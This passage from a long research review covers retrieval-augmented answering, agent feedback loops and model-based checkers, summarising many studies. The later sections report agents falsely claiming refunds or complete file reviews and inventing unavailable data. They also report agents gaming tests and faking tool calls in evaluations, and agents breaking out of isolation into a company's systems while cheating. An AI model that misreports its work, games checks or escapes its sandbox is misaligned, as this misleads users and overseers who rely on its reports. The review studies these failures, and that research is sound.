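4. The model writes an answer. It can use the passages, rely on what it learned in training, or mix the two.

A search agent, a model that can call a search tool repeatedly, makes more of these decisions. It writes the queries, picks which results to open from a list of titles and short extracts, and decides when to stop.

### Supplying a fact and using it

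Search is very good at correcting outdated knowledge. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts, such as footballers' clubs and the heads of companies, that had changed after the tested models' training data ended. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 23 percent of open questions about such facts. With search, 92 percent of the answers it gave were right. Six configurations of open models scored between 86 and 95 percent with search.

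Some of the remaining errors occurred even though the model could have found the right page. In August 2026 the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site.

Luna opened no page in 54 percent of the cases in which it used its normal web search. When Walters and colleagues gave all the models the same search results, answers based only on the extracts were outdated 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. The two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt.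 The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied finding a page, reading it and using it as separate steps. They took about 25 hard questions that each of two agents had answered wrongly from memory, and let the agents search, sometimes with the wrong answer restated in the conversation. Listing the right page first in the results often did not help, because the agent did not open it. Putting a passage that settled the question in the context raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, compared with a passage that did not settle it. In 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron had the decisive passage but kept searching until it reached its limit, and gave no answer.

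In a separate comparison on 100 questions, these agents received 20 results per search instead of 5. The share of the right documents they found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points either way.

### A query that contains the error

Suppose the model has drafted the sentence "Tower Bridge opened in 1886" and searches for support. The query "Tower Bridge opened 1886" is more likely to return pages that contain that year. One of them reports that the Prince of Wales laid the foundation stone in June 1886. The passage is accurate, comes from outside the model, and mentions the same bridge and year as the draft. If the model takes it as confirmation, it gives the user the wrong date with a citation.

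A search query written from the question alone, such as "When did Tower Bridge open?", doesn't include the year from the model's draft. Pages about the opening ceremony in June 1894 therefore have a better chance of ranking first, and the model can compare their date with its draft. Chain-of-Verification also keeps the draft out of its check questions, so that errors in the draft are less likely to influence the answers.

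Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much a wrong guess can distort a search. They wrote 200 collections of fictional documents, each with three supporting the right answer to a question and three supporting a wrong one. In one condition, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

With the wrong guess, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries that contained the wrong name rose from 14 to 79 percent. The share of trials in which the search results included a document supporting the right answer fell from 76 to 20.5 percent, and Luna's accuracy dropped by 43.5 points. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol lost 42 points in much the same way, although it never adopted the wrong guess in the 66 trials in which it opened a document that contradicted the guess. The search tool matched keywords, so a name in the query favored pages containing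 that name more strongly than it might in a modern search engine.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 21 points even though they found the opposing documents about as often as before, so most of the loss came after the search.

An instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, restoring nearly all the accuracy it had lost. The same instruction made MiniMax open more of the opposing documents and lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. The user's question contained the wrong name, so writing the query from the question would not have helped unless the system had first removed that guess.

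The order of search results can affect a model's answer even when the query is neutral. When Xiao and Yu swapped two results on an otherwise identical page, so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models gave that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the prompt contained the full text of all the evidence, they detected this effect in only one model.

### Passages that leave the question open

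The passage about the foundation stone does not give the date of the opening. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led study presented at ICLR 2025, calls a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Judging this does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it while answering a real question. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93 percent of the time.

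The researchers then used Gemini to sort the questions in three standard tests by whether the supplied passages were sufficient to answer them. In one test, which requires combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55 percent of the questions. Models often answered such questions incorrectly instead of declining.

Adding documents also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 19 percent. Some of that drop is welcome, since the documents answered some of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers when the documents contained enough information to answer correctly, so better search alone would not have removed all the errors.

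The leading models still answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so refusing all such questions would be a poor rule. The models sometimes recalled the answer from memory, used memory to fill a gap in the context, or guessed between two options.

Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when the passages they are given don't contain the answer. Pagadala and colleagues tested four of them with such passages, all on the right topic, using questions that each model had already got wrong from memory. Gemma 4 declined in 58 percent of cases, Qwen3.5 in 42 percent, gpt-oss-120b in 32 percent and Nemotron in fewer than 1 percent. Without new evidence, a model that did answer was likely to be wrong again.

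### Documents against learned knowledge

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model can go wrong by trusting either one. Current models readily follow a document when it is the only one they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. These answers are partly a reasonable reading of the task, since a user who supplies a sentence and then asks about it may want an answer based on it. When the prompt asked the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

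Commitment to an earlier answer had the opposite effect. When Claude first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence as a new source, it followed the sentence 85 percent of the time. Models were also less likely to abandon well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned 85 percent of the obscure facts and 54 percent of the famous ones.

This resistance is useful when a document is false, but it does harm when the document is true. Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages containing the right answer, with and without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16 points when its own turn confidently stated the wrong answer. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 33 points for Nemotron and 13 for gpt-oss-120b.

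There is some evidence that a model can process a correction and still give the outdated answer. Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured a footballer's old and new clubs at successive layers, the stages of computation between its input and its next token. The prompt contained both an outdated claim and the player's current page. In the failures, the model favoured the new club partway through the upper layers but the old club in the last ones. Gemma 4, by contrast, favoured the old club throughout.

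Prompts can make a model more sceptical of documents. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, altered 2,250 passages to make them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly with the altered passages, and 73.5 percent when the prompt told it to override anything that conflicted with established facts. Accuracy rose to 78.1 percent with a longer procedure, in which the model stated the document's answer and its own, found the premise on which they differed, and then decided between them. The ordinary system scored only 15 percent on common misconceptions placed directly in the context.

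Every document in these tests was misleading, so scepticism towards them was unlikely to cause errors. In the PayPal case, the model's memory was out of date, and a rule that favours established facts could have preserved the error. The model has to choose which source to rely on, and a retrieved page may be old, mistaken or written to mislead, sometimes with hostile instructions.

### Citations that do not support the claim

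A citation lets a reader check an answer, but the model also writes the citation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial tools for lawyers whose makers had promised that retrieval would largely prevent invented material. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The Stanford-led team wrote more than 200 legal questions, fixed its plan in advance, and reviewed the answers by hand. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

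The three tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had a lower hallucination rate than Westlaw's tool, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of questions.

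Westlaw's tool once attributed a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In a test question before the main study, Lexis+ AI applied a real abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A program that looks up citations could catch the first error, but to catch the second it would also need to check whether the ruling still applied.

The tools have changed since 2024, but the problem persists in research agents, which search many pages and write long reports. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions in *Cited but Not Verified*. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. The share of cited claims that the linked page supported ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

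The claims that failed, up to 61 percent, were not necessarily false. A language model judged the claims, and a claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for the uncited sentences before it. Walters and colleagues counted only citations to pages that contradicted the answer, and found them in 1 to 9 percent of mostly short answers. These citations were concentrated in outdated answers. On one type of question, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers were to pages that contradicted them, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

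Longer searches made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and those pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open research systems, each built from several cooperating agents. Cited sources supported 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 percent of the claims that needed a citation in the three systems. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors began with the agent that assembles the final report. About 31 percent of the system's errors were claims that this agent's inputs did not support. The rest were missing or incomplete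 citations, where the claim may have been sound. The weakest system ran on a small model and often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it.

Telling AI-Q's final agent not to use uncited information raised the supported share from 64.5 to 69.6 percent on a larger set of questions. Replacing the intermediate agents' notes with extracts from the original pages had almost the same effect. Both gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Unsupported claims were more common with a very small model. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), about 42 percent of cited claims lacked support even in the best configuration.

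### Searching during and after writing

A single search at the start can miss facts that a long answer needs later. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes FLARE, a method that can run further searches as the model writes. The model first drafts the next sentence without new documents. If every token in the draft has a probability above a set threshold, the software accepts the sentence. Otherwise, the software searches, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its context.

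Jiang and colleagues recognised that a wrong draft makes a bad query. In FLARE, they therefore deleted the uncertain words from the query or had a model turn them into a question. If the year in "Tower Bridge opened in 1886" had a low probability, FLARE could search for "Tower Bridge opened in" or ask when the bridge opened. But if training had led the model to give this wrong year a high probability, FLARE would not search.

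Two other methods from the same period assign the judgment differently. Self-RAG trains the model to write special tokens that assess the retrieved passages and its own text. Corrective RAG, as Chen and colleagues describe it, adds a separate evaluator that classes the retrieved evidence as correct, ambiguous or incorrect before the model answers. This can keep a bad passage from reaching the model, but the evaluator does not check the answer.

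Later systems often revise the answer after writing it. In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) automatically searched through 46,080 possible combinations of retrieval techniques. The best combinations in all six subject areas included a step in which a model reflects on its answer and revises it. They scored 3.8 percent higher on average than a basic system, but revision may account for only part of that gain.

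Recent work also tries to make agents stop when the evidence is missing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a search agent to decline to answer, and a language model judges the agent's citations during training. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests a search tool that can refuse a query and warn that its index may lack the information, though the agent can still answer from memory.

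Joren and colleagues built a check that can withhold a model's answer. One model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the generating model estimates the probability that its answer is right. A small statistical model combines the two into a score, and the answer is withheld if the score falls below a threshold.

| Method | Who judges relevance or support | Can that judge block the answer? |
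|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Software, using the model's token probabilities | No, it can only trigger a search and a rewrite |
| Self-RAG | The generating model | Only by the model's own choice |
| Corrective RAG | A separate evaluator, which sees only the passages | No |
| *To Answer or to Abstain* | A language model in training, the agent in use | Only by the agent's own choice |
| *Search Engines Never Say No* | The search tool | No, it can only withhold passages |
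| Joren and colleagues' check | A separate model, plus the generating model's confidence | Yes |

A developer can adjust the threshold to trade the number of questions answered against accuracy. Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to about 10 percentage points over using the model's confidence alone, though in one case it brought no improvement. The label does not show that the documents are true. A page that wrongly gave 1886 as the year Tower Bridge opened would be labeled sufficient, and if the model was also confident of that date, the wrong answer would probably pass the check.

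## Agent loops that revise after feedback

An agent loop can produce evidence about mistakes in the model's own output. If the model writes a program and a tool runs it, any error message is about that program. A retrieved page was written by someone who had not seen the model's answer, so it cannot identify a mistake in that answer.

### Which parts of the loop come from outside

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program handle leap years correctly. The agent works in rounds:

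1. It acts. The model writes a change to the program and a request to run some tests.
2. It observes the result. Ordinary software runs the tests and appends their output to the context. The output might show that the program wrongly accepts 29 February 1900.
3. It decides what to do next. The model may change the program again, run other tests or open another file.
4. It stops. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another request.

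Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the update to the context as

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where c is the context, a is the model's action and o is the observation. Only o carries outside evidence, and even that depends on the model, because the model chooses which tests to run. An agent that tests only 29 February 2024 gets a correct result and no sign of the fault in 1900. The model may also disregard the observation. The paper uses the term "feedback blindness" for models' tendency to repeat an earlier plan without taking a tool's result into account.

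In the basic loop, the model also decides when the task is finished. Developers can limit this by adding a check and a stopping rule. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 publicly shared loop designs by their main check. Half used a deterministic test, such as whether a command finished without an error; a fifth used a fixed rule about the text or code; and 22 percent used a model's judgement. Macedo did not run the designs, so the survey does not show how well the checks worked.

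### Early loops and their feedback

Early loops differed in how much of their feedback came from outside the model. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempted a task, wrote a short note on what went wrong, and tried again with the note in its context. Each experiment used a different source to signal that an attempt had failed.

For household tasks in ALFWorld, the signal was either a language model's verdict or a simple rule. The rule ended an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without writing notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

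For questions about Wikipedia articles, software compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. Revision therefore couldn't make a right answer wrong, as with the answer keys that Huang and colleagues criticised. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, which raised the success rate on HumanEval to 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. But a model that has misread a task can write tests with the same mistake, and its faulty program will then pass.

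*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave models a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The model used the tool's output to criticise its answer, then either revised it or kept it. ChatGPT's score on one set of factual questions rose from 51.8 to 62.0 percent with search, but only to 55.2 percent when it supplied the evidence from memory.

Revision raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5 to 77.0 percent without an interpreter and to 78.2 percent with one. A program that solves the wrong problem can still run without errors, so its output may contain no sign of the mistake. When the researchers' software allowed revisions only to wrong answers, accuracy reached 83.9 percent, 5.7 points higher than when the model decided which answers to revise.

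In code self-repair, the model explains what is wrong with its own program and then rewrites it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested this with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Once they accounted for the compute used by the repairs, the gains were often modest and sometimes absent. They suspected that poor explanations limited the gains, which were much larger when a stronger model wrote the explanations. In a small trial, GPT-4 also repaired programs more successfully with feedback from people than with its own.

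### When the feedback is complete and correct

A failed repair in these experiments could mean that the feedback was poor or that the model did not use it well. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out poor feedback by choosing writing tasks whose requirements a program can check completely. They used three families of 480 cases each:

- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words and include certain words or phrases.
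- Lexical: certain words must appear, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For the length tasks, it gave the current and required word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could see its earlier drafts and their reports, and could revise up to eight times. The run ended as soon as a draft met every requirement, so no later revision could introduce new errors. The model only had to correct errors, because the program detected them and ended the run.

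The 19 models' average success across the three families ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 percent. For seven of these models, the table shows the share of cases in which each met every requirement.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
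| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in only about three of its 1,440 runs. It needed the feedback on the length tasks, where only about one in 20 of its first drafts met the requirements. The strongest models repaired nearly every text when given a full list of faults, but many other models received equally good feedback and still failed. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B, which is four times its size.

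A model could also do better because its first drafts are closer to the target. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had models revise the same drafts in 240 of the length tasks. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6 percent of cases and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8 percent. Llama led three other small models by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points in all six comparisons, so it was better at revising.

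The researchers also measured how closely each model's edits matched the requested change in word count. If a draft is 12 words too long and the model cuts 8, only 4 are left to cut in the next round, so the draft gets closer to the target with each revision. Some models did not follow this pattern. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too many words when asked to delete and added too few when asked to add. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20.

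### Runs that repeat themselves

If a revision leaves the text unchanged, the model gets the same feedback and can get stuck. Depending on the task family, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, and 49 to 71 percent ended with three identical drafts in a row.

Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four. Repetition may not have caused the failures, since the model's inability to make the edit could explain both. When the researchers let 144 failed runs continue for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

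Deleting old turns had helped some models keep a running sum, and deleting old drafts might also help models revise. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had repeated a draft and continued each run twice, once with the whole history and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest report. Without the whole history, Llama was 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next draft, and GLM was 49 points more likely. Their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, to 21.7 and 8.3 percent.

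In tests with other models on the lexical and compositional tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the next draft more likely to be a repeat. Deleting it changed final success by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of nine model-task combinations, and the ninth had too few cases to be informative. The earlier drafts therefore explain some of the repetition but little of the failure. These models seem to struggle mainly with carrying out the edit.

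### Feedback on harder problems

The models had little to work out from the program's reports, because "delete 12 words" describes almost the whole repair. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on problems that required more reasoning or knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution, explained the mistake without giving away the answer. The model being tested received up to ten rounds of feedback.

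With these explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually reached 73.3 percent on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But all five models levelled off below the accuracy that the researchers estimated they could reach by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent below that estimate.

The researchers used o4-mini to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, had not fixed. On four tests, o4-mini attributed between 62.8 and 100 percent of these errors to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to feedback that was wrong or unclear. Preventing two Llama models from repeating earlier answers improved their results, but some errors remained. Neither the models' initial confidence nor their familiarity with the topic explained their resistance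 to feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect results on the writing tasks show that language models do not inevitably level off, but the model might still not make full use of an explanation of a hard mathematical mistake. The models in *Feedback Friction* were older, received less reliable feedback, and had more reasoning left to do after receiving it.

### Ignored errors and invented data

In longer tasks, an agent can receive a message that contains the solution and still not use it. In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) examined 1.5 million lines of logs from a system of agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid ways to use it. Some agents acknowledged the error and then repeated the same action.

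In the worst cases, the agent made up data it could not obtain, writing phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains". This is harder to catch than a repeated action because the agent can continue from the invented data without triggering another error message. Pei and colleagues report counts rather than rates, so their study does not show how common these failures are.

Their remedy, also called SCOPE, uses another call to a language model to turn each error into a general guideline, then adds the guideline to the agent's instructions during the task. On GAIA, the share of tasks solved in at least one of two runs rose from 32.7 to 46.1 percent, before the researchers added a second, parallel set of guidelines. Error correction accounts for only part of this gain, because 61 percent of the guidelines suggested better strategies instead of correcting errors.

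### Reporting work that did not happen

An agent can also report success when it has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In one type of failure, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database contains no refund. The agents claimed success in 35.6 percent of the conversations where the database showed they had failed.

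In the airline and retail conversations, 45 to 48 percent of failures ended with a claim of success. The share was 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. This suggests that an independent check reduces false reports, but Advani cautions that the telecom tasks differed in other ways. Across all the tasks, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning often included arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

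More recent agents make similar false claims about reading files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by asking them to review collections of documents or code that fitted within the models' context limits. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's context.

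In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Its final report falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and admitted it in only 19.6 percent. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read something from every file.

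GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which repaired at least 99 percent of the texts in the exact-feedback experiment, did much worse in the file reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol read something from every file in 41 of 100 runs. In 56 of the other 59, it misled the user by denying that it had missed any files or by not mentioning it. Claude Opus 5 read something from every file in 39 runs and misled the user in 36 of the other 61. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But in the file reviews, no program listed the remaining work, and the agents decided for themselves when they had finished. They already had the evidence they needed in their context, which included a record of every file they had opened.

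In a separate test, the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. A larger share of runs then covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

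Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. A grader that checks only the final report cannot tell finished work from a convincing false claim that the work is finished. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in Smyth and colleagues' study were released after that change, yet they misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

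### Satisfying the test instead of the task

Developers can avoid relying on an agent's report by accepting its work only when tests pass. But tests cover only some of what the user wants, so an agent aiming to pass them may do so without solving the problem, or may try to influence the scoring itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. Smyth and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit this pattern. Appearing to finish an easy task takes an agent about as much effort as finishing it, but appearing to finish a hard task takes much less effort than finishing it.

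A record of the agent's actions can help reveal such behaviour, but only if the agent cannot falsify the record. In one incident, agents meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A single incident does not show how common such faking is in ordinary use.

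### Keeping the diagnosis outside the model

A company can also run a feedback loop across versions of a model, using each version's failures to train the next. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for customer service at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The aim was to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion parameters.

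The in-house model handles some of the real conversations. A more capable model from another company continuously checks them for failures and determines the cause of each failure it confirms. If a tool or written policy was at fault, engineers fix that instead of retraining the model. Otherwise, the system finds the first wrong decision in the conversation, and the outside model writes a minimal correction that an independent verifier must accept.

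Training then uses two copies of the in-house model. One receives only the context the model had when it made the mistake, and writes a new response. The other also receives the diagnosis and the correction, and training moves the first copy's predictions towards the second's. The in-house model therefore makes the mistakes and serves as the teacher, but it does not identify the mistakes or diagnose their causes.

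The designers kept these judgements outside because they expected that a model diagnosing its own failures "would reinforce its own errors". If it judged a wrong refund to be correct, for example, that refund would never appear among the failures to fix, and later versions could repeat the mistake. The designers also wanted to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool.

The in-house model does not decide when a new version is ready either. Each candidate first handles simulated conversations, in which the system checks whether a refund or cancellation actually took place, whatever the agent told the customer. The candidate must score at least as well as the current version, both in these simulations and when the conversations are inspected. It must then pass a comparison with GPT-5.4 on real traffic, and a person must approve it.

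Over five rounds of training, the share of the in-house model's conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent, while GPT-5.4's share was 4.60 percent. These figures depend on the inspecting model's judgement, but customers' separate satisfaction ratings also improved, from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above. Jiang, Lei and colleagues varied how the model learned from the corrections, but did not test a version that diagnosed its own failures. The results therefore support the system as a whole, but do not show how much of the improvement came from diagnosing failures outside the model.

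## Using another model as the checker

Leaving fault-finding to an outside model, as CARE does, works only to the extent that the outside model makes different mistakes.

Developers who use a model as the checker have three main options. They can give the answer to a new session of the same model, which has not seen how the answer was produced, or to a different model. They can also set up a panel of models, which either vote separately or debate by reading one another's answers and revising their own.

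A fresh context, a different model and a panel are all external to the original generation, but they may still share its mistakes. A fresh context removes the earlier reasoning but keeps the same weights. A different model has different weights, but its developer probably trained it on much of the same public text. A panel has more chances to catch an error, but this helps little if its members all fail on the same cases. In a debate, members can also persuade one another to accept a mistake.

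### Three checkers with a common blind spot

Suppose a generator gets 10 percent of cases wrong, and each of three checkers misses 20 percent of those errors. If any checker flags an answer, someone corrects it. If the misses are independent, all three checkers miss an error with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Undetected errors then make up 0.1 × 0.008, or 0.08 percent, of all cases.

Suppose that every checker misses the same quarter of the errors, and that each independently misses 20 percent of the rest. All three then miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.256 of the errors, so 2.56 percent of all cases end as undetected errors, 32 times as many as before.

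Only part of the increase comes from the shared blind spot, because each checker is also worse than before. It now misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40 percent, of errors. A fairer comparison is with three independent checkers that each miss 40 percent, which would leave undetected errors in 0.64 percent of cases. With the shared blind spot, the figure is four times as large.

| Checkers | Independent, each missing 20% | Independent, each missing 40% | Common blind spot, each missing 40% |
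|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.64% | 2.56% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.10% | 2.50% |

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives the general formula. Let α be the generator's error rate, c the share of its errors in the common blind spot, and s the probability that a critic detects any other error. With m critics that are otherwise independent, the rate of undetected errors is

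α[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ].

As m grows, the rate approaches αc, which is 2.5 percent in the example, and adding more critics of the same kind cannot push it below that. Gutiérrez concludes that only something new, such as other evidence, tools or human expertise, can reduce c.

The formula assumes that every objection to a wrong answer leads to a successful repair, and it ignores the harm done by false alarms. If each of the three checkers also objects to 5 percent of right answers, independently, at least one objects to a right answer in 12.8 percent of cases. Because the checkers share a blind spot, they find a real error in only 7.4 percent of cases, so most objections are mistaken. Requiring two objections cuts false alarms to 0.65 percent of cases but raises undetected errors to 3.28 percent.

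### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

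Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. A developer who picks the most capable checker for a capable generator may therefore get one that makes similar errors.

The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves the generator's answer if the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of that half, it will approve 30 percent of the generator's errors.

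Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Some shared "wrong" answers may be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 test questions. On seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Faulty answer keys therefore inflate measures of correlated error, though it is unclear by how much.

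### A fresh session of the same model

The benefit of a fresh context depends on what it is compared with. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors, and had the same model review them in several ways. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported faults that matched a planted error.

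A fresh session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6 percent. A second review in the original conversation, with the first review still in view, scored 21.7 percent, which was statistically significantly lower. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1 percent, and the fresh session's lead over it was not significant. The first version of the paper reported that lead as significant, but it tested only the first of three runs, and Song later excluded another run whose records could not be verified.

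Removing the conversation also does not eliminate a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and for how easily other models accepted each generator's errors.

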